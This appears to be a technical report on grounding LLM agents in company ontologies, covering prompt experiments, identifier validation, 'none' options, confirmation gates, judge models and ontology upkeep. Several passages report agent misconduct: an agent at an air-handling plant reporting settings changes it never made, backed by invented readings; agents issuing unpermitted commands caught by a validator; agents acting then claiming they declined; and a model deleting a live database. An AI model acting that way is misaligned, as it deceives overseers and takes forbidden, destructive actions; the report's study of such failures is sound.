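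In a preregistered comparison, the derived ontology beat the published one by 2.1 points on average, though the advantage did not recur on Rhea. The result suggests that companies may do better to start with an automatic summary of their data in the prompt than with a carefully written ontology that does not quite match it.

Another possible explanation for all these gains is that any relevant text helps, whether or not it is an ontology. This is compatible with the first explanation, which concerns when added text is useful. Only a comparison with ordinary text containing the same facts can show whether the text has to be an ontology.

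### Axioms about pizza

In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues (2025) put an entire OWL ontology into the prompt. They used the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes and 800 axioms, and asked six models 51 questions, such as which pizzas have both onion and pepper toppings. The baselines were the question alone and the question with a hint to stick to pizza, and the hint made almost no difference.

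The researchers scored each answer by its cosine similarity to the correct answer, a measure of how close the two are in meaning. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 45.7% to 60.3% with the ontology. The largest gains came on simple facts about particular pizzas, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.2% to 82.3%. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, fell from 39.7% to 34.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 46.2% to 36.0% on questions that combined several rules.

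These percentages are not accuracy rates, because a wrong answer can be close in meaning to a correct one, as "mozzarella and ham" is to "mozzarella and tomato". The study shows that the models could use the ontology, but it doesn't show that they needed one, because it didn't test them with the same facts in ordinary sentences.

The ontology's format made a large difference. The researchers wrote the same ontology in four standard formats, and Llama 3.3 70B scored between 39.7% and 55.2% depending on the format. It scored 46.4% without any ontology, so the worst format lowered its score.

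### Using an ontology to choose the text

An ontology can also help software select text for the prompt. *OG-RAG* (Sharma, Kumar and Li, 2025) uses an ontology to sort the facts in documents into small clusters. For each question, it looks for the smallest set of clusters that covers what the model needs. Compared with other retrieval methods, this increased the recall of accurate facts by 55% and the correctness of answers by 40% across four models. People also traced answers to their sources 30% faster.

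This baseline is harder to beat than an empty prompt because the competing methods also gave the model text from the documents. The result suggests that an ontology can help find the right passage even if the model never reads the ontology.

*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) tested a similar idea on 145 questions about companies' financial filings and found no benefit over ordinary keyword search. A model with no documents answered 4.1% correctly, and every retrieval method raised this to between 10% and 12%. The ontology-based method scored 0.7 points below keyword search, a negligible difference. But nearly 90% of answers were wrong under every method, so the test had little chance of separating them. Lunyakin's system also ranked passages largely by keyword, which made a large difference less likely.

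The ontology did improve the citations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.515 for citing the right sources with the ontology, 0.027 higher than with the same kind of graph search without one and 0.052 higher than with keyword search. These small gains may matter to an auditor who has to check each figure.

Results for complete systems are harder to interpret. *AgentOnto* (2026), for example, reports 87.5% accuracy on data analysis, against 55.0% for the best competing system. But its ontology also guides the analysis and changes with feedback, so the prompt text is only one possible cause of the difference.

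### Tests that hold the text equal

Luong Tuan and Sanyal leave a comparison between prompts of equal length to future work. The closest published test is in Joo and Kim's *Narrow and Deep* (2026). They built an ontology of a real air-handling plant at their institute, and software turned its descriptions of sensors, equipment and past incidents into about 45,000 characters of prose and structured notes. They then tested four open models on nine tasks that replayed the plant's records, such as explaining why a machine had stopped.

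| What the agent received besides the tag names and units | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.566 |
| Text from the ontology | 0.777 |
| The same text with its sentences shuffled | 0.685 |
| The whole ontology as JSON | 0.717 |
| Tools for querying the ontology | 0.638 |
| The plant's documents behind a search tool | 0.597 |

The shuffled text had the same sentences and kept a little over half of the gain, so most of the benefit came from the facts and the rest from their order. The search tool's documents contained more information than the prompt text, but the tool did badly, mainly because the models called it in only 21 of 108 trials.

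The gain also depended on whether the text contained the answer. In the three tasks where it did, the rate at which models avoided the most tempting mistake rose by 45 to 70 percentage points. In two tasks about incidents the text did not cover, that rate rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other.

Joo and Kim then compared an ontology entry about a past incident with the original record from the plant's journal. Scores were similar with either one in the prompt, though the original record scored slightly higher in all four tasks. This is the most direct evidence here that relevant text helps whether or not it comes from an ontology. But Joo and Kim had to pick the right record for each task, and the plant's full journal and documents run to about 1.5 million characters, far more than the ontology text.

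The gain was about the same for a model with 9 billion parameters as for one with 750 billion. We would expect similar gains under the inverse knowledge effect, because no model had learned this plant's quirks in training.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) controls for length more strictly, but its task is less similar. A model was given information about how agents fail, to help it choose between several attempts at a task. This information was a taxonomy, a prose summary or raw excerpts, each cut to 100, 500 or 2,000 tokens. Accuracy was between 72.3% and 75.3% in all nine cases, and the raw excerpts did slightly better. Since 100 tokens worked as well as 2,000, the added text may have mattered little in any form.

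Another control would be irrelevant text of the same length, which would show whether a longer prompt changes the answers by itself. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) uses instructions for arranging office supplies as this control, with a token count within 1% of that of the real instructions.

### Plain sentences or formal notation?

A company that already has an ontology should probably convert it to readable text before putting it in a prompt. In *Open Ontologies*, Rovai (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 to list the axioms in nine ontologies. The model had an F1 score of 0.431 when given only the names of the classes and properties, but 0.323 when given the raw OWL files, even though the files contained more information. It scored 0.717 with tools that queried the files. Rovai built those tools and ran each test once, and listing axioms is not a typical business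 task.

*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a similar effect in a system that writes business bids. When the researchers converted a file of instructions from prose to nested XML tags, the number of sections that answered the client's question fell from 23 of 31 to 15 of 31. The model more often began by restating what the client wanted, apparently because the tags put the client's name first.

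### What the prompt cannot prevent

Joo and Kim's agents sometimes requested things that did not exist, even with an ontology to consult. In one trial, Qwen3.5-9B used the query tools twice to look up an entry that was not in the ontology, then gave no answer.

The researchers also let two larger models change settings on the live plant. They told the models the goal but not which setting they could change. A separate program checked all 61 commands and refused 25. Eleven of the refused commands were for changing the chilled-water temperature. The ontology's advice to adjust it together with the supply-air temperature was sound, but the agents did not have permission to change it.

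In one run, the agent sent no commands for more than three hours while it reported five changes to the settings and made up readings to confirm four of them. Text in a prompt could not stop the agent from sending forbidden commands or reporting changes it had not made. The program blocked the forbidden commands by checking them at the tool boundary, as Chethan's validator does with BOND-1, and its log recorded which changes had happened.

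## When does a valid identifier still point to the wrong thing?

A valid identifier points to the wrong thing when it belongs to something other than what the user meant. For example, an agent might enter S3, the riveting station, when the user asked about bonding. The membership check cannot catch this error, even with a better list, because it does not receive the user's request.

Valid identifiers that point to the wrong thing can be more common than invalid ones, as they were among GPT-4's Gene Ontology codes. Removing invalid values also does not always produce more correct calls. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a small model whose software blocked every nonexistent tool and parameter name. Invented parameters fell from 3.8% to zero, but the share of fully correct calls did not change. The remaining mistakes were calls to a real but wrong tool, or values in the wrong format, such as "us"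 for "US".

### What stricter checks can catch

Tesseract Academy's *Beyond existence* arranges checks on an agent's data in levels. The lowest, existence, checks that the ontology declares every term. The next, type, checks that a property suits the thing it describes. A birth date for a document fails this check, although the ontology declares both terms. The highest level checks that the data describe a possible state of the world, which rules out an event that ends before it starts. Tesseract Academy has built the existence check, regards the type check as standard reasoning, and calls the highest level open research.

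The same order works for tool calls, with one addition.

| Check | Error it catches | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Station BOND-1 | A list of stations |
| Type | A supplier's code entered as a station | The kind of thing each parameter accepts |
| Possible state of the world | A repair at S4 that ends before it starts | Rules about time, parts and so on |
| Match with the request | S3 when the user asked about bonding | The user's words and the stations' labels |

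Only the last row catches S3, and that row is not on Tesseract Academy's ladder. Riveting is a real station of the right type, and any figures the database returns for it describe real events.

### A station the plant does not have

Suppose a user asks the aerospace plant's agent about the painting station. The plant has only stations S1 to S6, none of which does painting. With a free-text parameter, the model might give 90% of its probability to PAINT-1, 5% to S6 (final assembly), 3% to S4 and 2% to S3. It will probably write PAINT-1, the validator will reject it, and the user can learn that there is no such station.

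With a strict enum, the mask removes PAINT-1 and scales up the rest, so S6 rises to 50%, S4 to 30% and S3 to 20%. This discards the best sign that no station fitted, which was the 90% on PAINT-1. The agent now probably fetches real figures for final assembly and may present them as figures for painting. The percentages are made up, but the mechanism is general.

An agent that reads the labels may notice that painting is missing and make no call. But some developers require a call whenever tools are available. *HobbyLM* does this because its small model could not reliably tell matching tools from mismatched ones. Larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when none of the tools was relevant, leading models made no call 80.2% of the time on average.

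Models also make this substitution without a mask. *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) describes a simulated home with two lights, a door lock and a living-room thermostat. When asked to turn on the bedroom air conditioner, which did not exist, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a command for it anyway. The 3B and 1.5B versions instead set the living-room thermostat to 26 and 24 degrees. Software could easily have stopped the 7B model's command because it was invalid, but the smaller models' commands would have changed the temperature in the wrong room.

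### Adding "none of these"

The simplest fix is to add a value such as `NONE` to the enum and instruct the model, in the value's description, to use it when no station fits. In the painting example, much of the 90% would probably move to `NONE`. This adds little overhead, but models do not always use it.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models pick one of the remaining options or abstain. The prompt stated that a wrong choice would lose a point, that abstaining carried no penalty, and that the model should abstain if no option was valid. The models still picked a wrong option on 9.9% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) to 52.2% (GPT-4.1-nano) of the questions. The rate was 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

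Missing knowledge explains only part of this. Claude Sonnet 5 still chose a wrong option 19.4% of the time when the right one was removed from questions it had answered correctly in every earlier run.

The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the size of the penalty. On mathematics questions it could solve, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9.1% of the time when the prompt also explained that there might be no valid option. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. These results may not carry over to station codes, but the tool's description should still state that the list may not contain what the user asked for, since this is easy to add.

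Examples in the prompt can help too. In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models requests for household devices or functions that did not exist. Qwen2.5-32B, now an old model, rejected 14% of them without examples and 69% with four.

Masood and colleagues use the model's probabilities instead of relying on it to choose "none". Their system picks a room, then a device in it, then an operation, and each list includes "none". It follows the most probable real option at each step and multiplies the three probabilities:

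*c* = *p*(room) × *p*(device) × *p*(operation)

The system refuses if *c* is below 0.27. It does not scale up the probabilities of the real options after setting "none" aside, as a mask would. So if "none" gets 80% of the probability at the first step, *c* cannot exceed 0.2, however high the probabilities are at later steps.

This system correctly refused 88.5% of requests that needed a function not shown in the home's description. A model of the same size, fine-tuned to write commands directly, correctly refused 24.5%. On familiar homes and wording, the fine-tuned model did slightly better, handling 89.7% of requests correctly compared with 86.2% for this system. Masood and colleagues set the threshold using test requests, and a company would need to set it using its own test requests.

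Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline when the tool it needs is missing, but the training examples have to resemble the hard cases. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), training on cases where the needed tool was absent did not help when a wrong tool with a plausible name was present. Training on cases that included such a tool raised correct refusals from 75.0% to 89.6%, but this only restored the model's level before any fine-tuning. This training also made the model worse at asking for confirmation with unfamiliar tools.

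### When several records fit

The opposite problem occurs when several records could satisfy a request. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about a launch when the contacts included more than one Alex. The models chose the right tool every time, but when they had to act without asking, they acted on the wrong person, document or event in 24% to 26% of runs. The rate was 26% whether or not the candidate records were retrieved first.

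The errors clustered in a few kinds of task. Without a safeguard, the models failed every task in which the right calendar event depended on dates or context, and every task with no single right answer. In the latter, any action counted as an error.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri then added a gate between choosing a tool and running it. The gate lets the call through only if the best candidate's score *s*₁ is high enough and far enough ahead of the runner-up's score *s*₂:

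*s*₁ > *τ* and *s*₁ − *s*₂ > *δ*

Two customers called Jane Smith might both score 0.9, which would satisfy the first condition but fail the second. In the experiment, the models applied this rule through instructions in the prompt, without calculating real scores.

The gate eliminated wrong-entity actions, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74.0% to 31.7%. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that it never asked for clarification unnecessarily, but they measured this only on tasks with one plausible candidate. The gate kept the agent from acting in 68.3% of all runs, while only about 8.3% of tasks had no single right answer. In about 60% of runs, then, it blocked the agent even though a correct target existed. For each wrong action it prevented, it also prevented about 1.6 correct ones. With a stricter version that also required the agent to record evidence for its choice, the agent completed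 only 26.0% of tasks.

These rates come from tasks designed to be confusing, so both errors and delays would be less frequent in ordinary work. But they show why a company should not put the same gate on every call.

A safeguard that takes less work is to show the user which entity the agent chose. For a report, the context that `annotate` adds already does this. For an action, the program can ask for confirmation with a message such as "Refund £40 to Jane Smith, 12 Mill Road, Leeds?" It should take the name and address from the record that the identifier points to. If the model writes the message instead, it may repeat the name the user gave, and the message will look right even when the identifier is wrong. Confirmation also takes attention, and people who have to approve every lookup will probably stop reading the messages.

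### Stricter checks before writes

It makes sense to save confirmations for actions that are hard to undo. The earlier rule for retries, which weighs the benefit *b* of a correct result against the cost *c* of a hidden mistake, applies to any action. Rearranged, it gives the confidence *p* an agent needs before it acts:

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If deleting the wrong record costs 99 times as much as deleting the right one is worth, the agent should be more than 99% sure. Suresh Babu and Indukuri sort actions into four levels of risk, which suggest a set of checks:

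| Risk | Actions | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Read, retrieve | Show the entity's name with the result |
| Medium | Draft, prepare | Show the name and let the user edit the draft |
| High | Send, share, update | Require a clear lead over other candidates, or ask |
| Critical | Delete, cancel, close | Always ask, and keep a way to undo the action |

The software has to enforce these levels, because models do not become more careful by themselves. *AgentAbstain* tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Of the tasks they should have declined, agents declined 63% of those that would have changed data and 62% of those that would only have read it. In 2.6% of these runs, the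 agent took the action and then told the user it had declined. Newer models may do better, but in this study the models that completed more tasks were not noticeably better at declining.

Mistaking one real thing for another can do serious damage. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Both databases existed, so a membership check would have accepted either. An account without permission to delete live data would have prevented the loss.

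Tools that create records need their own check. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes agents that searched for an incident with an identifier in the wrong format, found nothing, and created a new incident instead of updating the old one. The new identifier is valid because the agent just created it. A creation tool can reduce this risk by first searching for similar records and returning any it finds.

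### Can another model check the value?

Some developers have a second model judge each parameter value before the call runs. The judge can read the user's request, so in principle it could catch S3. But Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judges Follow the Reference* that judges are much better at recognising a value copied from text they can see than one the agent had to derive.

They tested seven judges on three sets of tool calls. Five were language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and two were scoring models that return only a probability. As is common in practice, the judges read a shortened history, with each tool result cut to 1,000 characters. In one case, an agent correctly took a rental car's identifier from a search result, but the identifier appeared 2,946 characters in, past the cutoff. All four judges shown in the example rejected the call.

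The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. On tasks where long tool results had been shortened, judges accepted correct values from the missing text 56 to 81 percentage points less often than values they could see. Even on another set where nothing had been cut, they accepted correct default values 14 to 51 points less often than visible ones, although the tool's description stated each default.

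A controlled test by Ma and colleagues suggests why. For 257 requests, they moved the correct value into an earlier tool result alongside seven wrong ones, placing it either near the top or past the cut. The table shows AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| What the judge could read | AUROC |
|---|---|
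| The correct value and some wrong ones | 92–100% |
| Only wrong values | 40–49% |
| The full history (three of the four judges) | 98–100% |
| Only wrong values, plus a derived reference | 98–100% |

When the correct value was hidden, the judges tended to prefer a wrong value they could see. The last row shows the proposed fix, DeRef. A separate model reads the full history without seeing the agent's value, then writes what the value should be and where it comes from. The judge reads this reference along with its usual input.

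DeRef improved all four judges on all three sets, by 1.4 to 22.1 points. For Qwen3.8-27B on the tasks with long results, AUROC rose from 78.9% to 95.1%, compared with 85.5% when the judge read the full history.

Judges also follow the reference when it is wrong. When Ma and colleagues replaced the right value in the reference with a wrong one, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the sets, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. They therefore recommend that a person, or a check independent of the judge, review high-stakes calls. They did not test the largest commercial models as judges.

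Station codes are derived values. A question about "the bonding station" does not contain S4, so a judge without the station list might reject that code. Looking up "bonding" in an ontology could supply the reference, "S4, Bonding". This seems promising, but the study did not test it, and a wrong lookup would mislead both the judge and the agent.

### One sensor with three names, two stations with one code

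All these checks depend on the software correctly tracking which identifiers refer to the same thing. Chethan's temperature sensor is labelled TT-4201, %IW64 and ReflowZone4 in three different systems. An agent without this information may treat the sensor's readings from the three systems as independent evidence about whether the station is within its limits. S4 has the reverse problem because it refers to a different station in each of the two plants.

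Mehmandarov and Waaler (2025), in *A Framework for Semantic Identifier Resolution and LLM Grounding in Engineering Systems*, address both with what they call reference contexts and public models. A reference context is a setting with its own identifiers, such as one plant or one supplier's database. Identifiers from different contexts count as different even if they look the same, so the aerospace S4 and the pharmaceutical S4 start out as two identifiers.

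A public model is a shared catalogue, run by an industry body for example, that gives each thing a stable identifier of its own. People then declare links, called proxy relations, between the catalogue and the local identifiers. Their example is a pump:

```
operator     P-4321     ──┐
contractor   EJ101A     ──┼── eqhub:pump_001
vendor       SN-9988X   ──┘
```

Two identifiers refer to the same thing if a chain of links of any length connects them, whichever way each link points. This is the symmetric, transitive closure of the proxy relation. P-4321 and SN-9988X therefore refer to the same pump, although nobody linked them directly. The two S4 stations are different because no chain connects them.

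An agent asked for a maintenance summary of P-4321 would first call `resolve("P-4321", context=operator)` and receive `eqhub:pump_001`. It would then call `getRelated` for the vendor's serial number and use that to find the right datasheet. A plain text search for "P-4321" could return a pump with the same tag at another site.

Following chains saves work, but it also spreads mistakes. If someone wrongly links EJ101A to a second pump that also has four identifiers, the rule merges the two groups and creates 16 false matches. A correct link can also cause a false match once it is outdated. P-4321 may name a position in the plant, while SN-9988X names the machine installed there. If the operator replaces the machine and links the new serial number to P-4321 without removing the old link, the rule treats the old and new pumps as one. Mehmandarov and Waaler allow typed links, such as a machine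 fulfilling a function, but leave the detailed rules for them to future work. They have not yet evaluated the framework.

The same caution applies to categories. Semantically Speaking's *Structure Is Not Grounding* gives the example of a person who is an "employee" in the personnel system and a "resource" in the planning system. Both records describe the same person, but the two words are not equivalent, since a resource might instead be a contractor or something else. An agent that treated them as equivalent could include contractors in a count of employees.

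For companies with several plants, Chethan recommends starting with a separate set of mappings at each site and adding a company-wide layer when someone needs to compare sites. Until then, every station code should appear with the name of its plant. The software can usually take the plant name from the user's account or the current session, so the model doesn't have to supply it and risk getting it wrong.

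## What does it take to build an ontology and keep it current?

A small ontology can take a few days to build if the facts are already on record, and much longer if someone has to discover them first. It then needs updating as the business changes, because an outdated ontology makes the software reject real machines and accept ones the business no longer has.

### Is it worth the cost?

Chethan concedes that upkeep is expensive but calls it "the cost of coherence", because agents without a shared ontology can diverge unnoticed. In a guest post for VentureBeat, Dattaraj Rao, an architect at the software company Persistent Systems, accepts that defining an ontology takes time. He argues that it standardises a company's processes and helps prevent hallucinations, but gives no measurements.

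*Development of Ontological Knowledge Bases by Leveraging Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual objections that large ontologies take a long time to build, depend on experts, and are hard to keep up to date. Critics also expect ontologies to become less necessary as models improve. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, whose employer sells semantic layers, reply that switching to a stronger model is no substitute for writing down the definitions.

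Each side is probably right about a different part of the ontology. A better model can work out more from messy documents and table names, so it may need fewer written definitions. But no model can work out a private code such as S4, so a company still needs an accurate list of its codes.

### How long does it take?

Chethan spent one to three days researching each industry, then four to eight hours writing its file. The software will not load a file that is missing any of the 45 required constants. However, the published check tests only whether each constant exists, so an empty list of stations would pass. Some constants, such as the random seed and the probability of a breakdown, are for the simulator, and an agent in a real plant would not need them.

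These were invented plants with 6 to 14 stations, while a real site can have thousands of pieces of equipment. Chethan describes creating an ontology for an old factory as "a different and often harder project". People have to trace the inherited codes and also agree on the contents, since two departments may define "cycle time" differently.

Khan and Farea (2026), in *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, show that software can do much of the work when good descriptions exist. They used 42 business services, including SAP's, that publish machine-readable descriptions of their records. Their program automatically loaded 8,481 fields and 1,499 links between record types. They manually wrote out 14 business processes, with 51 steps such as "create purchase order", and 45 links between those steps and the records they use. Those 45 links are few enough for a person to review in full.

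But the services' descriptions did not include machine-readable lists of valid codes, so Khan and Farea had to compile those by hand too. They listed only 26 codes, and a large company would have many more. When the agent received the lists as plain text, it stopped inventing codes but still used invalid field names in 46% of the runs that wrote data. With the full descriptions, it made an invalid call in 3 of 101 such runs. The simulated system that checked the calls used the same descriptions, so this result does not show how the agent would do on a live system.

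### A deployment with measured costs

The best figures on the effort required come from the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space. *LLM-Enhanced Semantic Data Integration of Electronic Component Qualifications in the Aerospace Domain* (De Santis, Balduini et al., 2026) describes a tool that checks whether an electronic component has already passed the tests for use in space. Engineers previously had to compare two databases by hand, which took about 40 minutes per component.

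The researchers built two replacements. One searched for similar records and had a language model pick the matches, which people then checked. It took 10 person-days to set up and 15 minutes of human work per component. The other used an ontology to join the databases. It took 60 person-days to set up and 5 minutes per component. With an eight-hour day (480 minutes), the two cost the same after *n* components, where

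10 + 15*n*/480 = 60 + 5*n*/480, which gives *n* = 2,400

| Total effort in person-days | 200 components | 2,400 components | 10,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 17 | 200 | 833 |
| Search and language model | 16 | 85 | 323 |
| Ontology | 62 | 85 | 164 |

An ontology is therefore worth the effort for a large, repeated task but not for a small one. De Santis and colleagues expect the break-even point to rise as language models improve, which partly supports the critics.

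Their cost model also leaves out upkeep. If the ontology needs maintenance and the search system does not, each day of maintenance adds 48 components to the break-even point. Ten days a year for three years would raise it from 2,400 components to 3,840. These figures are the developers' own estimates. The developers also used the ontology system's output as the answer key when they tested the search system, so the comparison does not show which was more accurate.

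The ontology was simple, with two main classes, and cleaning the data took longer than designing it. The databases contained 466 different manufacturer names, many of them variants such as "ABC Corp" and "ABC Inc.". A language model proposed 50 rules for merging them, and experts corrected nine of these in a two-hour workshop. De Santis and colleagues estimate that the experts would have needed at least several days without the model. About 50 people now have access to the tool, and the company is still evaluating whether it fits into their normal work.

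### Where can the entries come from?

Most companies already keep lists of their customers, suppliers and products in the systems that run the business. An ontology should draw on these instead of starting a second list that someone has to maintain. For factories, Chethan recommends three sources, in this order:

1. **OPC UA servers.** OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment. Many modern machines already run a server that describes the equipment and its signals, and a program can browse it.
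2. **Engineering files.** Design tools can export a plant's layout and signals in a format called AutomationML. These files contain more detail about signals, but someone needs access to the engineering software.
3. **The production software.** This has the fullest information, including products, staff qualifications and process plans, but usually takes the most effort to connect.

Chethan estimates that each connection would take weeks, but has not built any. For general business terms, Rao suggests starting from public ontologies such as FIBO for finance and UMLS for medicine. A company would then have to adapt these ontologies, which can supply definitions but not the company's own customer numbers.

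An existing system can also be a poor source. The Thales catalogue of past tests had no column for the part number, which usually appeared in a free-text note.

### Lists and definitions change at different speeds

A list of open orders can change every minute, while the definition of an order may stay the same for years, so it makes sense to update them differently. Software can read the list from the business system during each call or copy it on a schedule. A change to a definition affects every agent that uses it, so people should review the change first.

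*ChurnBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with changing data, gives an example from software licence management. Its registry records where each kind of entity comes from and how long a stored copy counts as fresh: one day for licence assignments and user status, seven days for prices, and thirty days for contract terms. The system never stores usage figures, so it fetches them from the source each time.

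Keeping the schema separate from the contents also makes each easier to change. *EvoOntology* (2026) describes an ontology with separate layers for its contents, its schema, and the tools agents use to read it. A developer can add a new kind of relation to the schema without changing the existing entries.

### What happens when the ontology is wrong?

Suppose the aerospace plant installs a painting station, S7, on Monday, and nobody adds it to the ontology until Friday. For four days the validator rejects every call about S7, although the database has the figures. The error message lists only S1 to S6 as valid stations, so the agent may tell the user that the plant has no painting station, or pick S6 and report on final assembly instead.

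The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the plant retires S2 but the ontology still lists it, a query about this week's drilling passes the check and returns no rows. The agent may then report a week without failures, as it did with BOND-1. A better solution than deleting S2 is to give each entry a start and end date and compare them with the period in the question, because a user may still want last year's figures.

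Even carefully maintained ontologies contain errors. Orzechowski and colleagues found that UniProt's published ontology requires decimal numbers for one property, but all 139 values of that property in the data are integers. The ontology also allows only one value per entry for five other properties, but some entries have two.

Repairs can be quick if the problem is mostly mismatched names. In the private graph where 94.2% of triples used different identifiers from the ontology's, an expert needed three hours to match the two sets of identifiers.

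### Snapshots and drift between agents

An update can also cause trouble if it arrives in the middle of a conversation. Chethan's design keeps all the agents in a conversation on the same snapshot, a timestamped copy of the ontology that nobody can edit. Software must also be able to list the differences between two snapshots so that people can see what changed.

The drawback is that a session that starts at nine will not include a machine added at ten. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) describes several policies for handling this trade-off. A company can require every agent to see the latest approved version before it acts, which suits regulatory reports. It can also let updates spread gradually, or recheck an entry only when an agent uses it. The paper does not establish which policy works best. One reasonable compromise is to fix the definitions for the session but check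 identifiers against the live list before any action that changes data.

Chethan's concern about versions came from an earlier platform on which several agents worked together. It had three problems, which Chethan calls semantic drift:

- **Different tools.** The main connection offered agents four tools, while the gateway that was supposed to combine all the tools offered none. Two agents with the same question could therefore give different answers.
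- **Different versions.** Nothing made the agents use the same version of the definitions, so one could work from an old list of stations and another from a new one.
- **Different names.** With free-text parameters, agents could call the same station "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area".

An ontology with enums would fix the names, and snapshots would fix the versions. Neither would fix the missing tools, which were a configuration fault, so Chethan also requires all agents in a session to have the same tools. Chethan does not report how often any of these problems led to a wrong answer, and tested the solution on a different platform.

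### Can a language model write the ontology?

Language models can draft an ontology quickly, but they invent terms here too. In *Extended NeOn-GPT*, Fathallah, Das and colleagues describe a system that takes a model through the steps an ontology engineer would follow. When they relied on the model's memory of existing ontologies, it produced classes and relations that did not exist. When they pasted in large parts of a real ontology, the model followed its instructions less closely. In the current version, engineers choose short extracts for the model to copy from.

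In one study, four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, each wrote one ontology for each of four subjects, from wine to sewer networks. Of the 16 drafts, 7 contained logical contradictions and 13 had serious design faults, such as a property with no domain or range. The study's system then ran a syntax checker, two reasoners and a fault scanner, and had the model correct the problems these tools found. This removed all the syntax errors and contradictions.

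A consistent ontology can still be wrong. In the wine ontology, GPT-4o declared 72 properties symmetric, meaning they hold in both directions, while the experts' version had one such property. If a company's ontology declared "supplies" symmetric, a reasoner would infer that the company supplies its own suppliers.

Quality also varies from one draft to the next. Orzechowski and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write three ontologies from the same summary of UniProt's data, at a cost of about 40 to 50 cents each. They then used each one to check the answers of seven models:

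| Source of the check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UniProt's published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Ontology derived from the data by a program | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude's first draft | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude's second draft | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude's third draft | 43.4% | 24.3% |

The third draft caught the most errors but also flagged nearly a quarter of the correct answers. At these prices, a company can afford several drafts, and it should test each one on questions with known answers before using it to reject answers.

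### Who approves a change?

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends using models to propose changes, and reasoners, tests and human review to determine which are accepted. Automated checks can reduce how much people have to review. At Thales, a language model extracted part numbers from the notes, and software looked each one up in the main parts database and compared the manufacturer and package. Experts saw only the entries that failed this check or had no part number. Reviewing thousands of records took them a few hours, compared with an estimated several weeks by hand.

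Relations are harder to check because there is often no list to compare them with. Khan and Farea compared a model's proposed relations with the 45 they had written by hand. The model proposed 53, of which 42 were right, and missed three. A reviewer could delete the 11 wrong relations fairly easily, but would need to know the business to notice the missing ones.

*AgentOnto* describes a system that records each entry's source and whether the entry has been confirmed, although another model confirms entries when the ontology is first built. Before accepting a correction, the system runs one set of questions to test whether the correction fixes the problem and another to test whether answers that should stay the same still do.

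The system's developers report that it passed 20 of 24 tasks at a consumer-goods manufacturer. The four failures came from one missing rule, for calculating market share across price segments, so a single gap in an ontology can cause several wrong answers. The system passed all 24 tasks once the developers added the rule, but these were the same tasks that had revealed the gap. The developers also report that the share of certain queries returning any data rose from 84% before launch to 100% in a week of real use, though a query that returns data can still be wrong, as S3 shows.

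In tests of this kind, the model's inconsistency can also look like a fault in the ontology. In one of *AgentOnto*'s comparisons, the model failed to repeat 7 of 29 answers it had previously got right, even though the ontology had not changed. A company should therefore run each question several times before and after a change, or it may reject a good correction because of chance variation in the model's answers.
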